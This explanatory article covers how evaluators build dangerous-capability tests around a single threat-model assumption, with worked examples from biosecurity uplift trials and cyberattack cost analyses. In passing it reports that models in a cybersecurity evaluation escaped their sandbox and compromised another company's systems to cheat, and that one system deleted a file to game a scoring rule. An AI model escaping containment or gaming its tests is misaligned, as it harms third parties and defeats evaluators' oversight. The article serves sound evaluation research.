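# How to structure an AI capability evaluation around a single threat-model assumption

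## What does it mean to test one assumption of a threat model?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do things that would help someone cause severe harm. AI companies run these tests before they release new models, and government institutes and academic groups run their own. Most concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI systems that act without a human in charge. No test can show directly whether a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so careful evaluators first write down how the catastrophe might come about, then pick a claim in that account that they are unsure of and test it.

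A *threat model* is a written account of who or what could cause a harm with an AI system, by which steps, and what must be true for each step to succeed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) says a threat model should yield realistic descriptions of the most plausible pathways to harm, along with the damage to expect from each. An earlier version of the AI company Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists the ingredients as actors, attack pathways, capability bottlenecks and types of harm. The actor can be the AI system itself, as in *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what AI agents do with dangerous tools within reach.

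### A threat model as a chain

A simple threat model for biological misuse might run like this:

1. A novice, with no laboratory training, wants to cause mass harm.
2. The novice obtains the materials and equipment.
3. The novice acquires the necessary laboratory skill with help from an AI system. **(Tested assumption)**
4. The novice completes the work, and the product functions.
5. The novice escapes detection for long enough to use it.

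Every line is a claim that could be false. The *tested assumption* is the claim that an evaluation is designed to check, which here is the third.

Even the word "novice" is ambiguous. It could mean a chemistry graduate or someone who has never held a pipette, and the two would perform very differently in a laboratory. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers routinely leave such details vague. Zhang proposes that evaluators write down the actor's characteristics, including prior knowledge, money and time horizon, before testing, much as medical researchers file an analysis plan before a trial.

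Breaking a disaster into steps is an old habit in engineering. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which split a nuclear accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. For the five steps above the combination is a product:

P(harm) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4)

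Each term is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the steps before it did. If AI help raised the third term from 0.02 to 0.10 (invented numbers), the product would rise fivefold, whatever the other four values are, provided AI help does not change them.

That proviso may not hold, because a model that teaches laboratory technique may also help with suppliers (step 2) or with staying hidden (step 5), and a person who learns that step 3 has become feasible may be more likely to start at all. We also can't infer the size of the risk from a fivefold increase, since five times a very small number can still be very small. Jackson and colleagues add that the classical method needs a list of the ways a system can fail, and nobody can write that list with much confidence for a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended setting. Reactor engineers mostly didn't have this problem.

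### The other working terms

A *risk scenario* adds details to a threat model, such as a class of targets or a time frame. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a talented developer who uses language models to write advanced ransomware quickly and sells it to several criminals. The paper uses "threat model" for a broad category of danger and "risk scenario" for the detailed story. Other writers include the steps in the threat model itself, as in the chain above.

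A *capability* is something a system can do when a user tries to get it to, such as working out from a photograph why a cell culture died. It counts as a capability even if no one ever tries. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, separates capability from realised harm, which also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and which filters catch its output. It splits a misuse path into three links and measures one link per test.

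A *proxy task* is a safe, scored task that stands in for the dangerous one. Shah and colleagues suggest testing whether a chatbot helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the process of building a biological weapon, since nobody can check whether the amateur could build one with the chatbot's help. This proxy is loose, because people can pass a written test on a technique they have never performed. For step 3, having a novice carry out a harmless lab procedure is a closer proxy.

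*Uplift* is how much better people do with the AI system than with the resources they already have. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with the model and H is their performance without it. If 10 of 100 novices finish a task with a search engine and 20 of 100 finish with a search engine and a chatbot, U is 2. If nobody finishes without the model, H is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. In a small study, one success among ten novices with the model and none among ten without it would make U infinite, and that could easily be luck. Measuring uplift still requires a comparison group, and Vaccaro and colleagues complain that reports of red-teaming (exercises in which experts play the attacker) rarely have one.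 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists uplift studies among the priorities for biological and chemical security.

*Elicitation* is the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, further training or more time. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which researchers raised a model's performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, largely by giving it tools and having it reason step by step. A low score can therefore result from too little elicitation. How much is enough remains unsettled. Shah and colleagues think that trying to outdo any likely attacker in every test is probably excessive, but they don't set a firm point at which evaluators can stop.

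### Three kinds of assessment

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers), sorts current practice into relative, bottleneck and threat simulation assessments. These differ in how much of the threat model's chain of steps they cover and in what the evaluator has to assume.

A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model its developer already judged safe without safeguards, the developer infers that the new one is acceptable too. The developer can make the same inference if the new model roughly matches one that particular safeguards made safe, as long as it gets similar safeguards. The tests are mostly automatic and take days. But any mistakes in the earlier judgement carry over, and the method assumes that benchmark scores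 move together with the abilities that matter for harm. That assumption is weaker near a level of concern, where a small gain in score could go with meaningful progress toward the danger. The Forum also notes that a model with an unremarkable general score may deserve a close look if it has gained a new modality that could help with laboratory work. A relative assessment can be done without reference to step 3 or any other step.

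A *bottleneck* is a step in the chain that currently stops most would-be attackers, so removing it would raise the risk markedly. In a *bottleneck assessment*, domain experts identify such a step, and evaluators test whether the model removes it. The Forum's example is laboratory skill for novices. If novices with the model still cannot do the work, the obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model, and the developer can claim that the risk is low without any safeguards. The developer is then making an *inability argument*, that the system is acceptable because it lacks a capability the harm requires.

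Whether a chatbot can teach technique matters only if the attack requires the attacker to learn it. An attacker might be able to hire a trained technician instead, or take a route that needs less skill. The Forum gives a comparable case. Experts might agree that thinking up novel biological threats is a bottleneck, and a model might fail a test of that ability yet still help in ways that nobody evaluated. Attackers can also combine a model that has good ideas with another that is better at carrying them out, but assessments usually test each model alone.

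A bottleneck assessment measures whether the model overcomes the step and relies on experts' judgement that the step is a real obstacle. Its reassuring conclusion depends on that judgement, so the assessment is built on a single assumption. If step 3 is necessary and the novice still cannot do it, the novice cannot complete this chain, however easy the other four steps are. If the novice can do it, that obstacle is gone, but the others may remain. The Forum recommends precautionary safeguards, further assessment, or both for a model that overcomes every bottleneck the experts can identify.

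A *threat simulation assessment* covers many consecutive steps in the chain. Novices might attempt a harmless version of a core sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators compare how many succeed. In cybersecurity, a model might have to find a new weakness in test software and build a complete attack on it with no human guidance. A developer can use this kind of assessment to argue that risk is low without first assuming which step is the obstacle. If the model does well, the result also gives some basis for estimating the size of the risk and judging proposed safeguards.

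Using a simulation means assuming that it resembles the real world, and this assumption fails in more than one direction. Organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, so participants skip much of steps 1 and 2, and the trial may overstate what an attacker could do. A negative result, however, may be due to too few participants or to a scenario slightly different from the one that would have worked. The Forum still regards simulations as the most direct measure of risk widely available, but thinks they are so expensive that developers may do better to run them periodically, as a check on the whole field, than on every model.

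The Forum says the line between bottleneck assessments and threat simulations isn't always precise. In the example chain, a trial in which novices perform a single laboratory procedure tests step 3. If they perform several in order, each depending on the last, the trial begins to test step 4. The point at which it becomes a simulation is a matter of taste. According to the Forum, the choice of method depends on the scenario and on how well experts understand its bottlenecks. In its idealised order, a developer starts with the relative comparison, moves on to bottlenecks if the comparison is inconclusive, and simulates the threat once no identifiable bottleneck is left. In practice, developers often run the three in parallel.

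### How this differs from a benchmark score

Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of a set of graduate-level biology questions correctly. The score might bear slightly on the third of the five steps if the questions concern practical technique, or it might not bear on any of them. A general benchmark ranks models but leaves the reader to guess what the ranking implies about harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states, "An impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability." A skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm.

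Gekker and colleagues give a good example of the guess going wrong. Several research groups have measured the cyber abilities of AI models with puzzles from CSAW, a long-running public hacking competition. Some of those puzzles test general computer science, including one maze that a standard search algorithm can solve. A model that solves it scores higher on what looks like a measure of cyber danger, though defenders have no reason to fear maze-solving. Gekker and colleagues also observe that nobody can say whether a model that succeeds at 5 per cent of its tasks is dangerous without knowing the threat model. That success rate may be useless to an attacker who gets one attempt at one well-guarded target, but it could be plenty for one who can try thousands of targets cheaply.

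The two differ in the order of work. In a bottleneck assessment, the evaluator starts with a claim about harm and then looks for a task that would provide evidence about it, so a reader can know beforehand what a high or low score would mean. The test format doesn't distinguish them, because bottleneck assessments often use question sets too, sometimes the same ones.

### Why evaluators accept a narrow test

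A complete test of the example chain would have a novice try to make a weapon. Law and ethics forbid that, as they do a trial attack on a working hospital or power grid. Even substitute tests can be dangerous. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, to obtain information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real networks and laboratories, and should not. Isolation also makes a test less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet.

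Vaccaro and colleagues warn that large studies with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models arrive much faster. The Forum estimates that a bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. That estimate cannot hold for every test of a single step, because a trial that puts novices in a real laboratory is slow even if its question is narrow.

A narrow test gives a result that evaluators can interpret, even when the trial is slow. Suppose a task has five steps and people succeed at each one half the time. Only about 3 people in 100 would complete all five (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031), so a group of 50 would produce one or two finishers. If AI help raised the success rate at one step from 50 to 80 per cent, the overall rate would rise from 3 to 5 per cent, and a trial of that size would almost certainly miss the change. If nobody finished, the evaluators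 might not learn which step had stopped them. In a test of that one step, the same help would produce 40 successes in 50 instead of 25.

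## Which assumption should be tested?

A threat model with five steps contains at least five testable claims, and usually more, because each step depends on smaller ones. Nobody can afford to test them all. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, puts the cost of a recent trial of whether chatbots help laboratory novices at $1.9 million, plus more than a year's work by a team of four. An evaluator who tests the wrong claim can spend that much without learning anything that affects the decision.

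A good candidate meets four conditions:

1. Informed people disagree about the claim, or admit that they don't know.
2. The conclusion of the threat model would change a good deal if the claim turned out to be false.
3. Evaluators can test it without creating the danger they are worried about.
4. At least one possible result would lead somebody to act differently.

The claim that chatbots can teach novices laboratory skills does well on the first two. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes a considerable gap before the trial between what digital benchmarks suggested and what models could achieve in a laboratory. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions before the trial from 30 superforecasters (people with a strong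 record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, then recorded how they revised their views of biological risk after learning the result. According to METR, the result surprised most of them, and several lowered their risk estimates somewhat. So there was good reason to be unsure of the claim, and testing it changed how some respondents saw the whole chain.

Evaluators easily forget the fourth condition. Gekker and colleagues put it at the start of the process, before any threat modelling. In their example, a decision maker must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system and fears that it could help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The decision maker cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction, so if that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the nuclear scenarios can be excluded. The concern then narrows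 to developers who already work at the facilities. They can already program and don't need to research the target from outside, so neither ability needs testing. That leaves the ability to move between systems inside the network, which Gekker and colleagues identified by asking about the decision and the attacker, without considering what the model is good at.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that experts should use historical precedent to identify barriers, and that small changes in the threat scenario call for different tests. For example, helping someone build a weapon requires different abilities from helping someone steal one.

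### The chain calculation

Take a chain of four steps with conditional probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3. All the numbers in this example are invented. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.012, or 1.2 per cent.

Suppose experts give a plausible range for each step. The table shows how the total changes when one step varies across its range and the other three stay at their best estimates.

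| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range | Resulting total | Spread of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.96% to 1.44% | 1.5-fold |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.9% to 1.35% | 1.5-fold |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.24% to 6% | 25-fold |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.4% to 2.4% | 6-fold |

Step 3 is the obvious candidate. In a simple product, moving one step from the bottom of its range to the top multiplies the total by the ratio between them, which for step 3 is 25 (0.5 / 0.02). A step's importance therefore depends on how uncertain we are about it, measured as a ratio, and not on its place in the chain. The ranges for steps 3 and 4 are almost equally wide (0.48 and 0.5), but uncertainty about step 3 spreads the total about four times as much because its range reaches close to zero.

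Engineers call this exercise sensitivity analysis. Jackson and colleagues recommend it as a partial check on AI risk models, because an error in an input matters less if varying that input widely hardly changes the final estimate.

A wide spread justifies a test only if the result could change the developer's decision. Suppose the developer will add safeguards if the total exceeds 3 per cent. Only step 3 can push the total past that threshold by itself, and it does so at a value of 0.25. The evaluators therefore need good evidence of whether step 3 is above or below 0.25, but not a precise value. If the threshold were 0.2 per cent instead, every total in the table would exceed it, so the developer should add the safeguards without paying for a test.

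The third condition can rule out a step that meets the others. If step 4 is whether the finished weapon works, a sixfold spread would be well worth narrowing, but nobody is allowed to run the experiment, so the evaluators have to keep that range and rely on expert judgement.

### Where the product misleads

People who estimate the steps separately tend to forget that each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and completes each of two steps nine times out of ten, while the other nine never complete either. Only skilled attackers get past the first step, so the rate of completing both is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 per cent. Estimated separately, each step has a success rate of 9 per cent, and multiplying the two gives 0.81 per cent, a tenth of the true rate.

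AI help creates the same problem. Jackson and colleagues note that a model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Most current risk models nevertheless assume that their parameters are independent, which the workshop paper says is "rarely justified". Correcting this is laborious, because five parameters form ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters form forty-five. In the four-step example, if step 3 is at 0.5 because the AI system teaches very well, step 4 has probably risen too. With both at the top of their ranges, the total is 12 per cent, twice the worst case in the table.

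A chain also describes only one route. If a second route avoids step 3 and succeeds 4 per cent of the time, the attacker still has that 4 per cent chance even if a trial shows that no novice can learn the skill step 3 requires, with or without AI. Fault trees, the diagrams of possible failures used in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, can represent several routes because they join events with "or" as well as "and". An inability argument needs a step that every route that matters requires. In biology, DNA synthesis comes close to being such a step for attacks that start from a digital sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls it a critical control point because the sequence becomes a physical molecule there, however the sequence was designed.

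Attackers on the same route can also substitute one resource for another. Someone who lacks skill may have money for better equipment or time for repeated attempts. If a single attempt at step 3 succeeds with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Attempts by the same person are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. A trial that gives each participant a few weeks and a fixed budget measures how well people with those limits perform step 3, so whoever writes the threat model has to state whether the attacker has the same limits.

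Defenders also adapt. Jackson and colleagues warn that most risk models are snapshots of one attack path against one assumed defence, and that a single representative chain may not represent the risk for even a year. An evaluator can draw several chains and look for a claim that many of them share.

### Bottlenecks, hard steps and scale

Gekker and colleagues list three kinds of critical capability for evaluators to look for: those that are bottlenecks for attackers, those that address the hardest parts of the work, and those that let an attack scale up substantially.

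The hardest step in an attack is often also the bottleneck, but not always. Writing reliable attack software may be the hardest part of a cyberattack and still stop few criminals, because they can buy it. A bottleneck can also be mundane, such as getting hold of a restricted material.

Scale is easy to miss with the chain calculation, because an AI system can increase the number of attempts without changing any of the probabilities. If an attacker makes 100 attempts, each with a 1.2 per cent chance of success, the expected number of successes is 1.2. If an AI system lets the same attacker make 10,000 attempts with the same chance of success, the expected number is 120. A test of whether the model improves a single attempt would find no uplift. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes something similar in biology, where expert users can have AI agents test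 and refine far more designs than they could before.

### How Google DeepMind looked for the costly stages

The probabilities above are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses costs instead. It argues that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to require a lot of time, money or expertise.

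They began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, taken from the records of Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They used these and other incident data to choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malicious software and attacks on previously unknown weaknesses, favouring kinds that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They divided each kind into the seven stages of the "cyberattack chain", a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin that runs from researching a target to achieving the attacker's goal.

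The misuse records show what attackers ask AI systems to do, but not what holds attackers back. To find the obstacles, the team studied detailed reconstructions of past breaches and then surveyed ten offensive security experts at Google. The survey covered thirteen very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. For each stage, the experts estimated the working days and direct expenses that a typical Google security expert would need to repeat the attack without AI. A colleague checked or independently repeated each estimate. The team converted days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any stage that takes at least 10 per cent of the attack's total resources.

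| Stage | Average share of resources | Average cost | Attacks counted (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious tools) | 35.94% | $206,700 | 9 |
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 19.20% | $44,800 | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as taking data) | 17.60% | $525,000 | 5 |
| Exploitation (using a weakness) | 9.82% | $19,300 | 4 |
| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | 8.30% | $15,800 | 4 |
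| Command and control (directing compromised machines) | 6.40% | $17,300 | 3 |
| Installation (keeping a foothold) | 3.20% | $8,300 | 2 |

The n column appears to count the attacks in which the stage passed the 10 per cent mark. With so few attacks, one unusual case can distort the average. When the team left out SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage operation, the average cost of the "actions on objectives" stage fell from $525,000 to $16,500 and its share fell from 17.6 to 11 per cent.

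Shares of cost behave differently from the probabilities in a chain. If AI made weaponisation free in an attack with this average profile, the total cost would fall by about 36 per cent, and the same budget would pay for roughly 1.6 times as many attacks. Making installation free would save only 3 per cent, so an evaluator with time for one test would choose weaponisation. But the estimates assume a competent professional who can complete every stage at some price. An amateur might be unable to complete exploitation at any price, so the ranking doesn't transfer to a threat model about novices. "Bottleneck" here also has a looser meaning: a stage that accounts for a large share of the cost, not necessarily one that stops most would-be attackers.

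Rodriguez and colleagues then used 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, the company behind Gekker and colleagues' paper, to test skills relevant to the bottlenecks. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, now several generations old, solved 11 of them. Its success rate was 40 per cent on operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30 per cent on malware development, about 11 per cent on reconnaissance and about 6 per cent on exploiting weaknesses. The team concluded that evaluators had concentrated on exploitation and neglected skills such as evasion, where models showed more promise.

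That conclusion doesn't fit well with the survey. According to the paper, evasion matters mainly during installation and command and control, which took the two smallest shares of an attack's resources. Help with evasion would therefore save an attacker very little time or money. It could still matter a great deal if most attacks end because the attacker is caught, but counting working days and dollars doesn't capture that. The choice of assumption depends partly on whether the evaluator thinks attackers fail because they run out of resources or because they get caught.

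### Doubts about the biological threat models

In biology, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) questioned the two threat models behind most published work. In one, a language model gives an attacker information and helps with planning. In the other, specialised AI tools trained on biological data help someone design a more harmful agent. The paper considered whether each threat model was sound and whether researchers had good methods for testing it, and found the evidence for both immature and often speculative.

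Their criticism of the information studies was partly about method. An early classroom exercise, in which students used chatbots to plan an attack, did not compare the chatbots with ordinary internet access. Later studies by the research organisation RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, made that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the model.

Peppin and colleagues also objected to the choice to test access to information. An attacker needs information early on, but must then make the agent and release it, which takes training, equipment and materials. They knew of no empirical study that connected better information with success at these later steps. In the chain calculation, if an attacker with a search engine already has a 0.8 chance of finding the necessary information, a perfect chatbot can raise it only to 1, which increases the overall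 chance of success by a quarter. A test could therefore find a real effect at that step even if the effect has little bearing on the risk.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models available at the time posed no immediate risk, but that part of their work is now out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on real-world uplift as mixed. It cites a newer study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with internet access alone. It adds that the earlier studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants and quickly became outdated as the technology advanced.

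The objection about the link has held up better. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumes that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that barrier in the Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, and found that language-model assistance produced no significant gain in novices' completion of the core laboratory tasks. Yet in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which covers work done entirely on a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Chan and colleagues caution against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies. Even so, an evaluator who tested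 only one of these links could have judged the same models' usefulness to a novice very differently from one who tested only the other.

Researchers disagree about whether laboratory skill is a bottleneck. According to an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, researchers have overstated the barrier posed by tacit knowledge (know-how that people acquire by practice and struggle to write down), and current models can accurately guide a user through hazardous virological work. Accurate guidance doesn't prove that a novice could follow it, but it gives evaluators a reason to keep testing the assumption as models improve.

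Peppin and colleagues recommend analysing the whole chain of biological risk, not only what models know about biology. Evaluators can follow this advice and still test one link at a time, because they need to analyse the whole chain to decide which link to spend money on testing.

### Novices or experts?

Some critics of the Active Site trial accept its result but object to its choice of participants. They argue that experts will benefit from a better model before novices do, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. On this view, a company that waits for novices to succeed could keep releasing stronger models long after they had become useful to someone with partial training and one specific gap in knowledge. The critics add that past attackers were often not novices. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate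 degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher probably sent the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

Others reply that there are far more novices. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder given the means, that is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. For the two groups to produce the same expected number of successful attacks, an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That is a large difference, though it could exist if novices almost never succeed. Experts might also cause more damage per attempt, and nobody knows whether the two groups are equally willing to attack.

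METR also sees value in the trial because experts had disagreed sharply about novices' baseline performance. The meaning of an uplift result depends on that baseline. If a third of novices could do the work with only the internet, laboratory skill would be a weak bottleneck even if chatbots added nothing. The comparison group therefore let the trial test the bottleneck as well as the model. METR expects the baseline to make later results easier to interpret, such as a gain of 15 percentage points in a future trial.

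This supports the trial as a sensible first step, and METR doesn't claim it was more than that. METR writes that the trial directly addressed a single threat model, and urges researchers to start piloting study designs for expert uplift now. Such studies will be harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is harder to score than performance of an established procedure, and work with potential for misuse needs closer oversight.

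Experts also vary much more than novices do. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology are both experts, and a small trial could easily put more of the strongest people in one group. Critics of the novice trial suggest a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with the model and a matched task without it, and half start with the model. Each person then serves as their own comparison. The design requires two equally difficult tasks, and the first must not teach people how to do the second.

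"Expert" is probably too coarse a category. Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university training in biology to gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts from a neighbouring field could use a model to work in a new one, while specialists would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Organised groups can pool their skills, and insiders can get round checks that would stop an outsider. States may see little relative improvement because they start from a high level, but even a modest gain could have greater consequences. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report uplift separately for each kind of user.

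The assumption that experts benefit first is plausible but untested, and specialists may gain less at steps they can already perform. Both novices and experts matter to a company deciding whether to offer a model to the public without biological safeguards, but there are more novices, which is a reason to test them first. A company that already applies those safeguards to the public and is deciding which scientists should have unrestricted access would learn very little from another trial with novices.

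## How is the assumption turned into a task that can be scored?

The claim "Chatbots can teach novices laboratory skills" is too vague to test. Two groups could recruit different people, set them different tasks and reach opposite results without either making a mistake. To turn the claim into a scored task, an evaluator has to make six choices. The table starts from a trial much like Active Site's and changes one choice at a time.

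| Choice | Original version | Changed version | What the changed test is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Offer the model through a service that the developer can withdraw | Publish the model's weights for anyone to download | Whether the model could teach novices after users have modified it |
| Actor | Someone with no laboratory training | A biology graduate | Whether the model fills gaps in partial training |
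| Help from the AI | A chatbot, with training in how to use it | The chatbot alone | Whether people benefit without being taught how |
| Comparison | The internet without AI tools | Older chatbots already in public use | Whether this model adds anything to earlier ones |
| Proxy task | Carry out a harmless procedure | Answer written questions about it | Whether novices can learn to describe the technique |
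| Success | Finish within eight weeks | Finish sooner | Whether the model saves time for people who would have succeeded anyway |

Each changed version is a reasonable test of something, but its result would not settle the original claim.

Zhang surveyed how twelve developers' safety policies describe the actor. The AI company Magic describes a talented computer-science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Other policies mention only a "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actor. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so a trial with people who have never studied science would test a weaker actor than its policy describes.

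Zhang describes two imaginary attackers to show why this matters. One is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone with little money. This person already has the knowledge, so evaluators should test whether the model helps with planning, and should recruit participants with real expertise. The other is a group of five criminals who have money and rented tools but know little about their target. For them, evaluators should test whether the model speeds up research on targets over several sessions. A policy that said "moderately capable actors" would cover both and give evaluators no reason to choose one design over the other.

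### The insider example

Gekker and colleagues work their infrastructure example through to a score. In it, an official must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers attack the facilities where they work.

Experts will read the result and advise the official, so the test cannot produce an automatic verdict but can give partial results that need interpretation. The official is limited to one jurisdiction and the next year, so the evaluators test against the security products that local infrastructure uses now or will install within the year.

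Because the attackers are insiders, the evaluators have already dropped programming and outside research on the target. The test also leaves out the break-in and covers only "lateral movement", which means getting from one machine to more important ones on the same network while keeping the ability to run malicious code.

Finally, Gekker and colleagues define success. The system must produce code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, in 10 per cent of attempts. They also suggest requiring that standard security products would probably miss it, which excludes code that basic defences would stop before it did any harm. The 10 per cent is a working assumption, and they don't derive it from anything. (Setting such levels in advance is a problem of its own.)

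The official could not tell from a low score whether the system helps outsiders break in. But a high score should worry the official about outsiders too, because they also have to move from machine to machine once they are inside.

The example has a weakness that Gekker and colleagues don't discuss. The threat model concerns a developer working with an AI system, but the score counts only what the system's code does. A competent programmer could repair code that almost works. Suppose the system's code succeeded unaided in 4 per cent of attempts and a developer could fix the code in a further 20 per cent. The system would score below the threshold, even though the developer and the system together would easily pass it.

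How narrowly to define the capability is partly a matter of convenience. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, an earlier account from the same company under its present name, discusses whether finding software weaknesses is one capability or several, divided by type of weakness. It advises choosing whichever definition evaluators can test efficiently and the decision maker can use. It also urges them to debate the definition at this stage, because disagreement among experts does less damage before the results arrive than after.

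### When the proxy measures something else

Suppose the assumption is that an AI system can discover unknown weaknesses in software. An evaluator gives the system a program with a flaw and hides a piece of text that the system can reach only by using the flaw. The system passes if it submits the text.

Gekker and colleagues explain why this natural design can fail. If the flaw appeared in the system's training data, the system may remember the solution. If the flaw is newer but someone has published it, a system with internet access can look it up. Either way, the evaluator has measured recall or the use of a known flaw, not discovery. Disconnecting the internet prevents the search but makes the test less realistic.

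The obvious remedy is to write a new, unpublished flaw. Rodriguez and colleagues got some of this protection by using unpublished challenges. Evaluators can also disguise an old task. Gekker and colleagues propose disguising it enough that connecting the new task to the old one is harder than solving the new one, though they admit that this is difficult to check. With a new flaw, evaluators could in principle leave the internet connected, since there would be no answer to find, but they would then have to contain a system that is trying to attack software.

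Scoring rules can also fail. In one debugging test, an AI system had to produce output identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file, returned nothing and received a nearly perfect score. In another case, a model printed a command and its correct output without running the command, evidently because it had seen the challenge in training. Gekker and colleagues therefore want evaluators to work out in advance every kind of output that would pass, and to check that none is easier to produce than the intended one.

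All-or-nothing scoring can also hide the relevant ability. A model that gets nine-tenths of a task right and fails at the end receives zero. That may be fair if the threat model is an AI system acting alone, but a human attacker might need help with only one part. Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, provides scores for both whole tasks and sub-tasks, and the sub-task scores suit a threat model in which AI helps humans. Zhang suggests giving the model hints that represent what the actor already knows, so that it can't fail at a step where the actor wouldn't have needed its help.

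*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the account of the Los Alamos pilot, requires a procedure representative of one that somebody would use under a reasonable threat model. A harmless procedure that depends on different manual skills from the threat would be easy to score but would tell us little about it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these evaluations, mentions that OpenAI turned a multiple-choice written test on laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic, so nobody can pass it by eliminating wrong answers.

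### Compared with what?

The evaluation has to compare the model with what the actor could already use, because an attacker who loses access to the model still has everything else. If 30 of 100 novices complete a task with a chatbot and 25 of 100 similar novices complete it with a search engine and textbooks, the chatbot accounts for about five of the 30 successes.

In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues gave the comparison group search engines, public databases, online textbooks and educational sites. Participants could read discussion forums but not post in them, and they could not ask for help by email or message. Firewalls blocked all known tools based on language models, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the internet, the models and training in using them, so the trial measured the combined effect of the models and the training.

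These restrictions make the comparison clean but somewhat artificial. A real novice could ask a knowledgeable person, and by 2025 an ordinary search already came with an AI answer, so the trial compares today's models with a kind of internet search that is becoming less common.

An evaluator could instead compare a new model with those already available. When OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025, it found that leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which anyone could download, performed comparably on biological troubleshooting. By that comparison, gpt-oss-120b would seem to add little, though Zhang recounts that OpenAI still concluded that releasing it could add new capabilities. Small additions can also accumulate. If each of ten successive models raised novices' success rate by three percentage points, the total would rise by 30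 points without any single test showing a large change. It seems wise to also compare each new model with a fixed baseline without AI.

Gekker and colleagues call the increase in risk over existing resources *marginal risk*. *Absolute risk* is the direct risk from the system, and *residual risk* is what remains if its safeguards hold. A developer can report low residual risk for a model with high marginal risk, so readers need to know which one the test measured.

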